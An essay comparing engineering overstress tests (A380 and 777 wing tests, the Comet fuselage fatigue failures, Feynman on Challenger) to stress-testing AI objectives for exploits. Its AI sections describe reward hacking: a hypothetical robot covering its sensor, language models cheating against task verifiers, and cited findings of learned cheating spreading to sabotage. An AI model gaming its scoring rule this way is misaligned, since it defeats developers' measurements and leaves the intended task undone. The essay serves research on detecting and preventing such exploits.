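# Overstress and accelerated life testing as a model for testing AI objectives

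## What overstress tests are and what it means to test an AI objective

In an overstress test, engineers load an item more heavily than they expect it to be loaded in service. The item may be a crane hook, an aircraft wing or a circuit board, and the load may be weight, pressure, heat, voltage or vibration. Learning how a product fails through ordinary use is slow and sometimes dangerous. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) mentions communications satellites, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years.

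AI developers similarly write a goal or scoring rule, train a system to score well on it, and may find out only afterwards that a capable system can score well without doing the intended task. They could instead run a strong search on the scoring rule before training, see what it finds, and use the results to infer what a more powerful system would do.

### Stress, strength and the operating envelope

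In mechanics, stress is the force per unit area inside a material. Engineers who test products use the word more loosely for any condition that pushes an item toward failure, such as heat, voltage or weight. Strength is the greatest stress an item can withstand without failing. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines failure to include rupture, collapse, excessive deformation, and anything else that leaves a structure unable to function as designed. A door frame that has sagged until the door won't open has failed, even if nothing has broken.

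A unit fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength, either because the stress rises or because the strength declines with age and use. A process that causes a failure is called a failure mechanism. Examples include fatigue, which is the damage that builds up in a material under repeated loading, and corrosion.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the makers intend an item to work. For a structure, the top of that range is the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. The safety factor is the ratio between the load the item must withstand and the limit load. A bookshelf with a limit load of 40 kilograms and a safety factor of 2 must hold 80 kilograms. If it holds 80 in a test, its strength that day was at least 80 kilograms. The test alone doesn't establish whether it would have held 90, or whether it will hold 80 again in ten years.

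### Four uses of an overload

The simplest use of an overstress test is to accept or reject a single item. A proof load is an overload that an item must survive before it goes into use. In 2002 Siemens Westinghouse, a power-equipment company, asked the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a custom-built cradle that hooks to a crane and holds parts of a boiler system while workers set them in place. OSHA replied in *Rigging equipment for material handling; custom-designed accessories* (2002) that, although the maker had already calculated the cradle's capacity, it still needed a test at 125 percent of its rated load before use, so a cradle rated for 10 tonnes must lift 12.5. The owner has to repeat the test only after a repair or modification that affects the safe working load.

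Proof tests in spaceflight follow the same idea. They are meant to catch bad workmanship or flawed material in the tested unit. Because that unit has to fly, NASA loads it above the limit load but below its yield strength, the point where harmful permanent deformation begins.

Engineers can also overload a structure to confirm the margin in its design. They multiply the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, by a safety factor to get the ultimate load. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires an airplane's structure to carry its limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and to carry 1.5 times that load for at least 3 seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must therefore hold 150, though it may be bent afterward. For launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft, NASA usually builds an identical copy of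 the flight structure and loads the copy to its ultimate load. Passing is then evidence about the design, but the builders still have to check the workmanship of the flight units.

An accelerated life test predicts how long a product will last. Engineers raise the stress, record when the test units fail, and use a model to convert those times into a lifetime at normal stress. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing machine bearing. At 8 loads of laundry a week, half of such bearings fail within 12 years. At 112 loads a week, half fail within roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor, the lifetime at normal stress divided by the lifetime at test stress, is 14. The stress here is the pace of use, and engineers convert the test lifetime by multiplying it by this factor. This assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads whether they come quickly or slowly. If constant running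 heated the grease and spoiled it, the prediction would be wrong.

The remaining use is to find weak points. In a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, engineers raise the stress in steps until the item fails, though despite the name they do not try to predict its life. They might shake and heat a circuit board harder and harder until a connector works loose, then ask why it did and whether the same thing could happen in normal use. If it could, they change the design and test again. It is hard to judge whether a failure could happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which a manufacturer spent heavily to remove a failure that only the high stress of the test could have produced.

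### Objectives, optimizers and exploits

An objective is what an AI system is trained or told to maximize. It may be a reward function (a formula that scores behavior), a second model that grades the first, or a goal stated in ordinary words. An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on the objective. Examples include reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earned reward, and a short program that tries 200 options and keeps the best.

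In a hypothetical example, a sensor low on the wall of a room measures the dirt on the floor from 0 to 100. Each minute, a cleaning robot earns 100 points minus the reading, so it can earn at most 6,000 points in an hour. The designers want a clean floor, and the score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that.

The first test uses a weak search. The robot can only drive and vacuum, and a program tries 200 random routes and keeps the one with the highest score. On that route, the reading falls steadily from 100 to 0 over 40 minutes and then stays there. The robot leaves the floor clean and earns a good score, with about 2,000 points while it cleans and another 2,000 in the remaining 20 minutes.

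Now the designers give the robot an arm and a far more capable learning program, which practices for a million simulated hours. The program learns a different sequence of actions, in which the robot fetches a cloth, carries it to the wall and hangs it over the sensor. The robot earns nothing during the two minutes this takes, but the sensor reads 0 for the other 58 minutes. The robot collects 5,800 points and leaves the floor as dirty as before.

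Covering the sensor is an exploit, a behavior that scores high on the objective while failing to do what the designers wanted. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Getting stuck under the sofa also fails the designers, but it isn't an exploit because it scores badly, and an optimizer would discard it. The scoring rule was the same in both runs, but the search strength changed. Search strength is how capable an optimizer is of finding high scores, given its skill, its budget and the actions open to it. All three mattered here. Without the arm, the robot could not have covered the sensor however much it practiced, and with the arm but only 200 random tries, it would almost certainly have left the cloth on its shelf.

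*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar robot, which minimizes visible clutter by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The paper also collects 26 surprises from real research, some of them welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game remembered for a move that broke the conventions human players had learned. A strange behavior with a high score may therefore be an exploit or a discovery, and someone has to inspect what the system did, not just its score, to tell which.

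### The proposed correspondence

The proposal is to treat the scoring rule as the thing under test and the optimizer as the thing that loads it.

| In an overstress test | In a test of an AI objective | For the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | The objective | Points for a low dirt reading |
| Load | Search strength | The arm, the skill of the learning program, the hours of practice |
| Failure | An exploit | A cloth over the sensor |
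| Service | Use by a future and stronger system | A later robot trained on the same points |

Reliability engineers have begun to apply their methods to AI, though mostly with other loads in mind. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes accelerated testing among the methods that transfer, and lists stresses such as reworded queries, imbalanced training data and misleading content planted where an AI agent will read it. The item under test in that paper is the AI system, whereas in the table above the AI system supplies the load and the rule that scores it may fail. The paper's conditions for a reliability claim still apply. The tester needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence, and that evidence can stop being valid when the system changes, much as a modified crane cradle needs a new proof test.

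Failure has to be defined carefully, because an exploit can earn the same score as a real success. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading language models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks. Each task had a verifier, a program that checks the result and awards the score. The models passed the verifier 4,848 times. A separate language model judged that about three quarters of those passing attempts were cheating and the rest were honest solutions. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand for 49 tasks and found no honest solutions among the attempts it had labelled as cheating.

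### Why a developer would want such a test

If a developer doesn't overstress an objective before training, the system being trained will do so during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained to work in teams of AI agents. Its developers had audited the training tasks in advance, but according to the paper, the real test came when increasingly capable teams were trying to maximize reward. The developers merged 305 fixes during the run. One set of coding tasks had left reference solutions where the agents could read them.

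A flaw discovered at that stage does more damage, because training rewards whatever scores well and so strengthens an exploit once the system has found it. The damage may also spread. *Avalon-M1* cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

Some developers therefore have an attacker look for exploits first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that searched the training tasks for ways to cheat. It found many that the developers had not seen before. Much like HALT, they fixed these and ran the agent again, which found more, and repeated the process until it found no exploits in any task. The developers kept auditing throughout training because the model might discover shortcuts the agent had missed, and the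 share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent.

The larger attraction is the chance to prepare for systems that do not exist yet. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to attack and repair the verifiers of 102 command-line tasks, then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it cheated successfully in 99.3 percent of attempts on the original tasks. Moving the verifier out of the agent's reach lowered this only to 96.1 percent, and the weaker model's rounds of attack and repair lowered it to 63.1 percent. The weaker model therefore found flaws that the stronger one could exploit, but left many others in place.

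Studies disagree about how exploits vary with search strength. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used deliberately flawed reward functions and found that more capable agents often exploited them more, in some cases with a sudden change of behavior once capability passed a threshold. However, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reports that optimizing the flawed reward led to hacking in only five of the nine settings in that study. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in programming agents. Strong and weak models both did well on the tests they could optimize against, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests, although they always dropped somewhat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that never cheated on the standard tasks did cheat on harder versions, so the absence of cheating can reflect an easy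 test.

An engineer testing a crane cradle knows its rated load and can exceed it by a quarter. A developer testing an AI objective today can apply a stronger search than anyone now uses, but the system that eventually works under the objective may be stronger still, and may have actions available that nobody included in the test. Engineers have faced versions of this problem with wings, fuselages, electronics, safes and ciphers, and their inferences from overload to service have sometimes been right and sometimes badly wrong. What has to be true for us to infer behavior in service from behavior under a test load?

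## Aircraft wings loaded until they break

To certify a new airliner, the manufacturer usually builds a complete airframe that will never fly, fixes it in a rig and bends its wings upward until they carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers often then keep increasing the load until something breaks. They have good reason to treat the result as a guide to how the wings will perform in flight, but that reason depends heavily on what they knew before the test.

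### How the test works

In steady level flight the wings support the airplane's weight, a load of 1 g. The load rises when the pilot pulls out of a dive or the airplane hits a gust. Designers of all large airliners must allow for 2.5 g with the flaps in, according to *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. That is the limit load for maneuvers, so the ultimate load is 3.75 g. Normal flight reaches about 1.3 g at most, according to The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*.

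In the rig, machinery applies the loads that the air would apply in flight. *Static testing of a A400M complete structure* (2008) describes a test of a military transport plane that used 125 hydraulic actuators to load the airframe and measured stress at 6,000 places. Engineers raise the load in stages. FlightGlobal reported that when Boeing tested a 50-foot section of 787 wing, its engineers raised the load by 10 percent of limit load at a time until they reached 130 percent, then increased it steadily until the section failed. The pauses between stages let engineers compare the measured stresses with the calculated ones before going further.

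The pass mark, 1.5 times limit load for 3 seconds, comes from sections 25.303 and 25.305 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Section 25.305 also forbids deformation that interferes with safe operation at any load up to limit load. A wing that jammed its control surfaces when it flexed under such a load would not comply, even if nothing broke. In an earlier A380 test, according to Flight International, Airbus held the wing at limit load for about 45 minutes while engineers operated the spoilers and ailerons, which are movable panels on the wing. The European rules, CS 25.303 and CS 25.305, set the same factor and duration (SKYbrary, *Ultimate Load*).

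### Where the factor of 1.5 came from

The safety factor of 1.5 came from experience rather than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to American practice between the wars. In the early 1920s designers used a nominal factor of 2, and design loads varied by type of airplane. The US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. By then engineers had noticed that airplanes with a strength of about 1.5 times limit load were flying safely.

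Zipay and colleagues point out that the Air Corps had already adopted the factor of 1.5 when it began using an aluminum alloy that, in one sheet of the period, broke at 1.55 times the stress that permanently bent it. They add that the same ratio ran from 1.25 to 1.53 for the wood and steel then in use. Both facts count against the popular story that 1.5 is simply the ratio for aluminum.

They also estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would cut an aircraft's structural weight by about 4 percent, and that lowering it to 1.25 would cut the weight by 10.5 percent. To show the effect on safety, they use a deliberately simple model in which loads follow a bell curve centered on zero and every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is 3 standard deviations from zero, about 1 load in 740 exceeds it. With a factor of 1.5, the airframe breaks at 4.5 standard deviations,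 which about 1 load in 290,000 exceeds. With a factor of 1.4, it breaks at 4.2, which about 1 load in 75,000 exceeds, so a break is roughly four times as likely.

Airliners occasionally meet such loads. Zipay and colleagues list several that broke up in storms or severe turbulence, including a Boeing 707 in 1966 that met a gust well beyond its design limit. They also describe a Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985, experiencing up to 5 g, before the crew regained control.

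*Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters* (Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann, 1987) reviewed the arguments for lowering the factor, which had been in use for more than 50 years. Engineers could by then predict loads and stresses more accurately, which seems to justify a smaller margin. Opponents could reply that better prediction also lets designers remove strength that cruder methods had left in the structure by accident. Designers later did something similar with the A380.

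### The A380 and the 777

On February 14, 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse were running what should have been the last of about a dozen static tests on the A380, whose airframe had already withstood its limit load. Both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their resting position (AINonline, *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure*, 2006). Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, said the wings ruptured at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load (HeraldNet, *A380 wing tests*, 2006). Most reports gave 1.45, which is 3.3 percent short of the 1.5 target.

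Airbus had calculated the wing's strength with a finite element model, a computer model that divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each. To save weight, the company had trimmed the wing until its calculated strength only just met the requirement. Garcia said the model had shown "no margin at ultimate load". The calculation was therefore right to within about 3 percent, but with no margin, even an overestimate that small left the wing short of the requirement. Airbus seems to have expected the wing to pass. Its engineers had previously said that after the ultimate-load trials they would run another test to measure the strength left in the wing.

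Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of EADS, Airbus's majority shareholder, ruled out a second test. Flight International quotes his reason: "We have enough elements to prove that the wing is good". He had an interest in saying so, since the A380 was already six months late. But his argument had some merit, because the engineers had learned from the test where the wing was weakest and by how much their model had overestimated its strength. They could then correct the model and work out how much metal to add.

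Airbus then began strengthening wings on the production line and redesigning the parts for later ones. Kingsley-Jones, reporting from the company's wing engineering site in Britain, wrote that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed the findings and approved the approach, but not yet the modifications themselves. Airbus would submit the details with its certification documents later that year. The repair was a small one in which engineers bolted metal strips to some of the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the wing. A Flight International article reproduced in *A380 modification because of the test results*, a thread on a pilots' forum, gives the added weight as 16 kilograms of strips and 14 kilograms of bolts. The A380 later received certification to the same standard as other airliners.

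Boeing's 777 had passed the same test on January 14, 1995. Aviation Week reported that the wings bent about 25 feet over two and a half hours and snapped under a load of 500,000 pounds, at the failure point Boeing had forecast. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking load as 154 percent of the maximum expected load. Relative to the maximum load expected for each plane, the 777's wing was only about 6 percent stronger than the A380's. The load required for certification fell between the two results, but both supported the calculations.

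In September 2019, when Boeing tested the 777X, a newer version of the 777 with carbon-composite wings, the wings held but the fuselage broke. Boeing had bent the wings up more than 28 feet, compared with about 9 feet in normal flight. At 1.48 times limit load, the bending squeezed the underside of the fuselage until its aluminum skin buckled and tore. The Columbian reported that regulators would probably accept a local reinforcement, backed by analysis, without another full test.

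### Why the result applies to flight

A wing test uses the same kind of load that the wing will meet in service. Engineers can state that load in pounds or newtons, measure it in the rig and in flight, and calculate how far the test load exceeds the service load. They also have evidence for the range of service loads. Section 25.301 of the US rules requires manufacturers to check their methods of calculating loads against flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. The A400M's builders calibrated sensors on the first aircraft for this purpose. Search strength has no agreed unit and no comparable record of its range in service.

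The engineers also predict the load at which the wing will break and where it will break. An airliner will meet far more combinations of speed, weight, fuel and gust than anyone could reproduce in a rig, so the manufacturer relies on a model for most of them. In Hoversten's *Then & Now Under Stress*, Mark Jenks, then in charge of developing the 787, described the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test". If a wing breaks near the load and at the place the model predicted, engineers have some reason to trust the model about loadings they never applied. If the wing merely survived one loading, with no prediction to compare the result with, the test would give them little evidence about any others.

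That trust doesn't automatically extend to a new kind of structure. Section 25.307 allows manufacturers to rely on analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for structures of that type. Jenks said Boeing was "lower on the learning curve" with the 787's composite wing than with metal ones, and so planned more tests. Airbus could use analysis to justify its wing despite a failed test partly because the method had just proved accurate to within 3 percent on that wing.

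### What a safety factor covers

Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives the standard list of what a safety factor protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Hansson, a philosopher of technology, separates the first two from the rest because an engineer with enough measurements can describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities. It is much harder to estimate the probability that the calculation itself is wrong.

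Even the probabilities for loads and materials are unreliable at the extremes, where they matter most. Hansson notes that test data on a material often fit two different statistical curves equally well. The two curves give similar probabilities for ordinary samples but can give enormously different ones for the rare, very weak samples. The figure of 1 in 290,000 above has the same problem, because it assumes that the bell curve holds far beyond commonly observed loads. Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers should use probabilistic methods alongside safety factors, not instead of them.

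Zipay and colleagues define the safety factor much more narrowly. For aircraft and spacecraft, they write, it covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They explicitly exclude mistakes in the analysis, variation in materials and faulty manufacture. The disagreement comes partly from differences in practice, since aerospace engineers already allow for variation in materials when they choose the strength values for their calculations. The narrow reading is also sensible because a wing that has lost part of its margin to a bad calculation has less left for a violent gust. Airbus followed this reasoning with the A380 and added metal to make up the missing 3 percent, rather than asking regulators to let the safety factor absorb it.

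A factor of safety on one load gives little protection against a different one. On the first space shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the boosters' ignition had a higher frequency than expected and matched a frequency at which the orbiter naturally bends, according to Zipay and colleagues. A strut buckled, and NASA used water to suppress the sound on later flights. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, cites the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in 1940, as an example of an unforeseen way of failing. The bridge's designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it.

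The bridge also violates an assumption that safety factors usually need, which is that a smaller load or dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains this with an example from toxicology. Toxicologists take a dose that did no harm to animals and commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, then by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others. An animal dose of 100 milligrams becomes a human dose of 1 milligram, which is safe only if the smaller dose is no more dangerous. An engineer who tests a wing at 150 tonnes and approves it for 100 makes the same assumption about loads, and for a single upward bend it is a very good one.

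A static test is less useful for loads that repeat. Hansson writes that engineers may need one safety factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, because each factor guards against a particular failure mechanism. A static test bends the wing hard a few times, while an airliner's wing bends a little on every flight for decades. Airbus therefore ran a separate fatigue test on a full-scale A380. EASA's *Wings* (2012) reports that this test found cracks in the front spar, one of the wing's main beams. The Comet, an early jet airliner, shows what can happen when engineers use the same airframe for an overload test and a fatigue test.

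### Feynman and the "safety factor of three"

Engineers can also compute a safety factor from the wrong numbers. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, examines how NASA had judged the rings safe to fly.

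On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. NASA had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials divided the second depth by the first and called the result "a safety factor of three".

Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. Suppose engineers build it to carry a certain load without damage, and the first time that load crosses, a beam cracks a third of the way through. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. NASA's ratio compared depths of damage rather than loads, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule out three times as much on the next flight.

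NASA did have a mathematical model of the erosion, but its engineers had fitted the key formula to data on a similar material. The formula made erosion proportional to the heat raised to the power 0.58, so doubling the heat would deepen the erosion by about half. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve, so when the model predicted erosion of one third of the radius, the actual depth could be two thirds from that cause alone. The strength of the gas jet added more uncertainty, because it depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty. Airbus's model, by contrast, had predicted the breaking load of a whole wing to within 3 percent.

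Feynman found similar reasoning about the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule, taken from the Federal Aviation Administration, allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. A cracked blade counted as a failure. NASA later set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power, the running time at which it had already found cracks. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

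## The Comet fuselage, where an overload test hid a weakness

Airbus loaded one A380 airframe to measure its strength and used another to test how long it would last. In the early 1950s the British company de Havilland ran both kinds of test on a single piece of fuselage from the Comet, the first jet airliner. The piece withstood about 16,000 simulated flights. Two Comets in airline service then broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 flights, killing 56 people.

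### What de Havilland tested

The Comet began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952. To be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, with the cabin kept at roughly the air pressure found at 8,000 feet. The pressure inside was therefore about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the pressure outside, a difference engineers call the working pressure, or P. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) puts P about 50 percent above the usual figure. Each flight applied and released this pressure once, which makes one cycle.

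British rules required a design strength of 2P and a proof test to 1.33P, which the cabin had to survive without permanent deformation. De Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested to 2P, partly because it wanted an extra margin against a burst window or door. Its engineers also believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would never fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for British airliners, shared this belief.

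For these tests the company built two cabin sections. The front one was 26 feet long and ran from the nose almost to the wing, with typical windows, hatches and a door. Engineers pressurized it about 30 times to between P and 2P, and 2,000 more times to slightly above P, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. They wanted to know whether the cabin would hold pressure, not how many flights it would last.

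British engineers began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins only around the middle of 1952. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at a pressure somewhat above P, to allow for differences in fatigue strength between cabins of the same design. In July de Havilland went back to its front section and began repeatedly applying P. After about 16,000 applications, a fatigue crack that started from a small defect at a window corner ended the test. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made many more than 800.

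Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overloads might have lengthened the section's life. He had accepted the result anyway because 16,000 cycles was far more than any Comet had flown or would soon fly. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew then, but the overloads may have produced much of the margin he relied on.

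### The accidents and the water tank

On January 10, 1954, the Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba while climbing through about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board looked for possible causes. It thought fire was the most likely cause, and it considered fatigue mainly in the wings. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because their repeated loading tests had wrongly convinced them that it was safe from fatigue.

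After many modifications, none of which dealt with fatigue in the cabin, the Comets returned to service on March 23. On April 8 a second one, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard.

Each aircraft had passed a proof test at 11 psi, or 1.33P, about two months before its last flight. Those tests could not show how much the fuselage would weaken with further flights.

Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. His staff took G-ALYU, which had made 1,230 pressurized flights, put its fuselage in a tank of water and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They used water because a cabin pressurized with air could have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts, and about every 1,000 cycles they raised the pressure to 11 psi. After some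 1,830 cycles in the tank, for a total of about 3,060, the cabin split during one of these higher loadings. The investigators thought the timing mattered little, since a few more cycles at P would also have split the cabin.

The split began at the corner of an escape hatch. In the wreckage of G-ALYP, investigators traced the first fracture to a roof opening for a radio aerial and found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole there. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* uses these findings to correct the popular story that the square passenger windows failed. But those windows had the same weakness, and de Havilland's own test section had cracked at one of them.

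One witness, Walter Tye of the Air Registration Board, doubted that fatigue explained the accidents. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. The Farnborough engineers answered that nominally identical structures under high stress vary in fatigue life by a factor of at least 9, while these three failures differed by a factor of just over 3. Tye could suggest no other cause, and the court found that fatigue had destroyed G-ALYP. It attributed the Naples accident to the same cause, but had less evidence because searchers had recovered very little of that aircraft.

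### How the overload strengthened the specimen

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so this looked safe. After the tank test, Farnborough's engineers attached strain gauges close to the corners to measure how far the metal stretched. They estimated from the readings that the stress at the very edge was 43,000 psi at working pressure.

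De Havilland objected that if this were right, the edge would have carried 86,000 psi at 2P, about 30 percent more than the alloy could bear. Yet the front section had survived 2P.

The court's technical assessors explained the paradox. Stress rises in proportion to pressure only while the metal is elastic, meaning it returns to its original size when unloaded. Near 2P, the metal at the corners passed that limit and stretched permanently, by too little to see, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the corners, which were now slightly too long for their space. This left the corners in compression even with no pressure in the cabin. Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* compares this compression to a reduction in the average stress of every later cycle. The pressure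 had to cancel the compression before it could pull on the metal, so fatigue cracks took longer to form and grow.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect was. Under its specification, the skin alloy had to withstand about 45,000 psi before it stretched permanently by 0.1 percent. Suppose the corner could never carry more than that. At 2P it would carry 45,000 psi instead of 86,000. Releasing the pressure would still subtract the full 86,000, leaving the corner with 41,000 psi of compression. The next application of P would add 43,000, for a final tension of only 2,000 psi. On an ordinary Comet, the same corner would go from zero to 43,000 psi on every flight. Real aluminum hardens as it stretches, so the overload reduced the tension by less than this calculation suggests.

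The FAA calls this change cold-working. Engineers sometimes do it deliberately to make a part last longer, and it might have helped the Comet if every aircraft had received the same treatment. But no Comet that de Havilland sold had been pressurized to 2P. The company had therefore measured the fatigue life of a cabin that was stronger, where cracks began, than any cabin in service.

### How much the overload explains

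The sources disagree on some numbers. One passage of the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives about 30 pressurizations of the front section between P and 2P, while another gives two at 2P and nearly twenty below that. The report also gives both 16,000 and 18,000 for the cycles at about working pressure. The larger figure probably includes the earlier 2,000. For G-ALYU, *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) gives 1,231 flights and 1,825 test cycles, a total of 3,056 rather than the usual 3,060.

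A more important disagreement is about the order of the loads. Kobayashi and Terada write that de Havilland applied 2P once every 1,000 cycles during the fatigue test, whereas the inquiry says the overloads came before it. They may have confused de Havilland's test with the Farnborough test, which did include a higher pressure of only 1.33P about every 1,000 cycles. Either sequence would have lengthened the section's life.

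| Cabin | Highest known pressure | Other loads | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2P | None | 16,000 to 18,000 at failure |
| G-ALYR, tested later | P in the test | Earlier service only | 5,248 when the first crack appeared |
| G-ALYU, tested in the tank | 1.33P | Earlier service, then simulated gusts | About 3,060 at failure |
| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | 1.33P | Airline service | 1,290 at failure |
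| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | 1.33P | Airline service | 900 at failure |

De Havilland left the wing loads out of its test, and the test of G-ALYR shows that this distorted the result, as the overload did. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) applied working pressure to this Comet, which had made 747 pressurized flights, without bending its wings. The first failure came after about twice as many cycles as in G-ALYU, and the cracks grew at about a quarter of the speed. Atkinson et al. concluded that the simplified loads in such tests tend to give a longer life than the structure would have in service.

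The front section was also built differently from a real cabin. De Havilland had closed the open end with a stiff bulkhead, close to some of the windows, and had fitted fewer windows than a real cabin had. The assessors could not tell whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker. Kobayashi and Terada think it reduced the strain.

The FAA attributes the section's long life "in large part" to the overload, while the assessors called the overload at least a partial explanation. The assessors' more cautious wording seems better. Leaving out the wing loads could account for a factor of about 2, which would raise G-ALYU's 3,060 cycles to roughly 6,000. That leaves a factor of nearly 3 to reach the section's 16,000. The overload is the best explanation for this remaining difference, but the bulkhead and ordinary variation between cabins could have contributed. With only one specimen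 tested in each way, nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed.

### Separate specimens and designs that tolerate cracks

The court advised that manufacturers would probably have to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. The Air Registration Board had already decided to require at least two airframes of certain new types. A British rule of July 1956 then required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". Testing a complete cabin avoided the bulkhead problem, and testing an unused one avoided the overload problem. *Testing the Comet*, a letter by the engineer Bent to a professional magazine, gives the Comet as the reason modern test programs still use two specimens.

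Testing a fresh specimen gives a more accurate estimate of fatigue life, but testing only one cannot show how much fatigue life varies between aircraft. De Havilland had designed the Comet on the safe-life principle, under which engineers estimate how long a structure will last without significant cracking and retire or repair it before then. If the estimate is too high, nothing else protects the passengers. According to Wanhill and colleagues, airliner designers adopted fail-safe design in the late 1950s, which requires a structure to also survive damage large enough for inspectors to find easily. Designers usually achieve this by giving the load more than one path, so that if one part breaks, others can carry its share.

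The Comet's cabin lacked this protection where it was most needed. According to a later analysis that Wanhill and colleagues cite, it could have survived a long crack midway between certain notches in its frames. It could not survive one along the line of the notches, where it had no straps to stop the crack. Inspectors had little chance of catching such a crack in time. In the G-ALYR test, Atkinson and colleagues, who had stripped the paint from the corners to look for cracks, found that about 90 percent of the time to failure had already passed when a crack was a quarter of an inch long.

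In 1969 an F-111 military aircraft lost a wing to fatigue that began at an undetected flaw in the metal. The US Air Force then turned to damage-tolerant design, in which engineers assume that a new structure already contains flaws. They calculate and test how fast cracks will grow from these flaws, and schedule inspections to find the cracks before they become dangerous. Engineers still use the safe-life principle for some parts, including most landing gear, because it is hard to give those parts a second load path.

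### Repairing an AI system against its own test

AI developers deliberately change what they are testing when they repair a scoring rule or retrain a model between two searches for exploits. A better result the second time shows that the repairs worked against that search, but it is much weaker evidence about exploits the search never reached.

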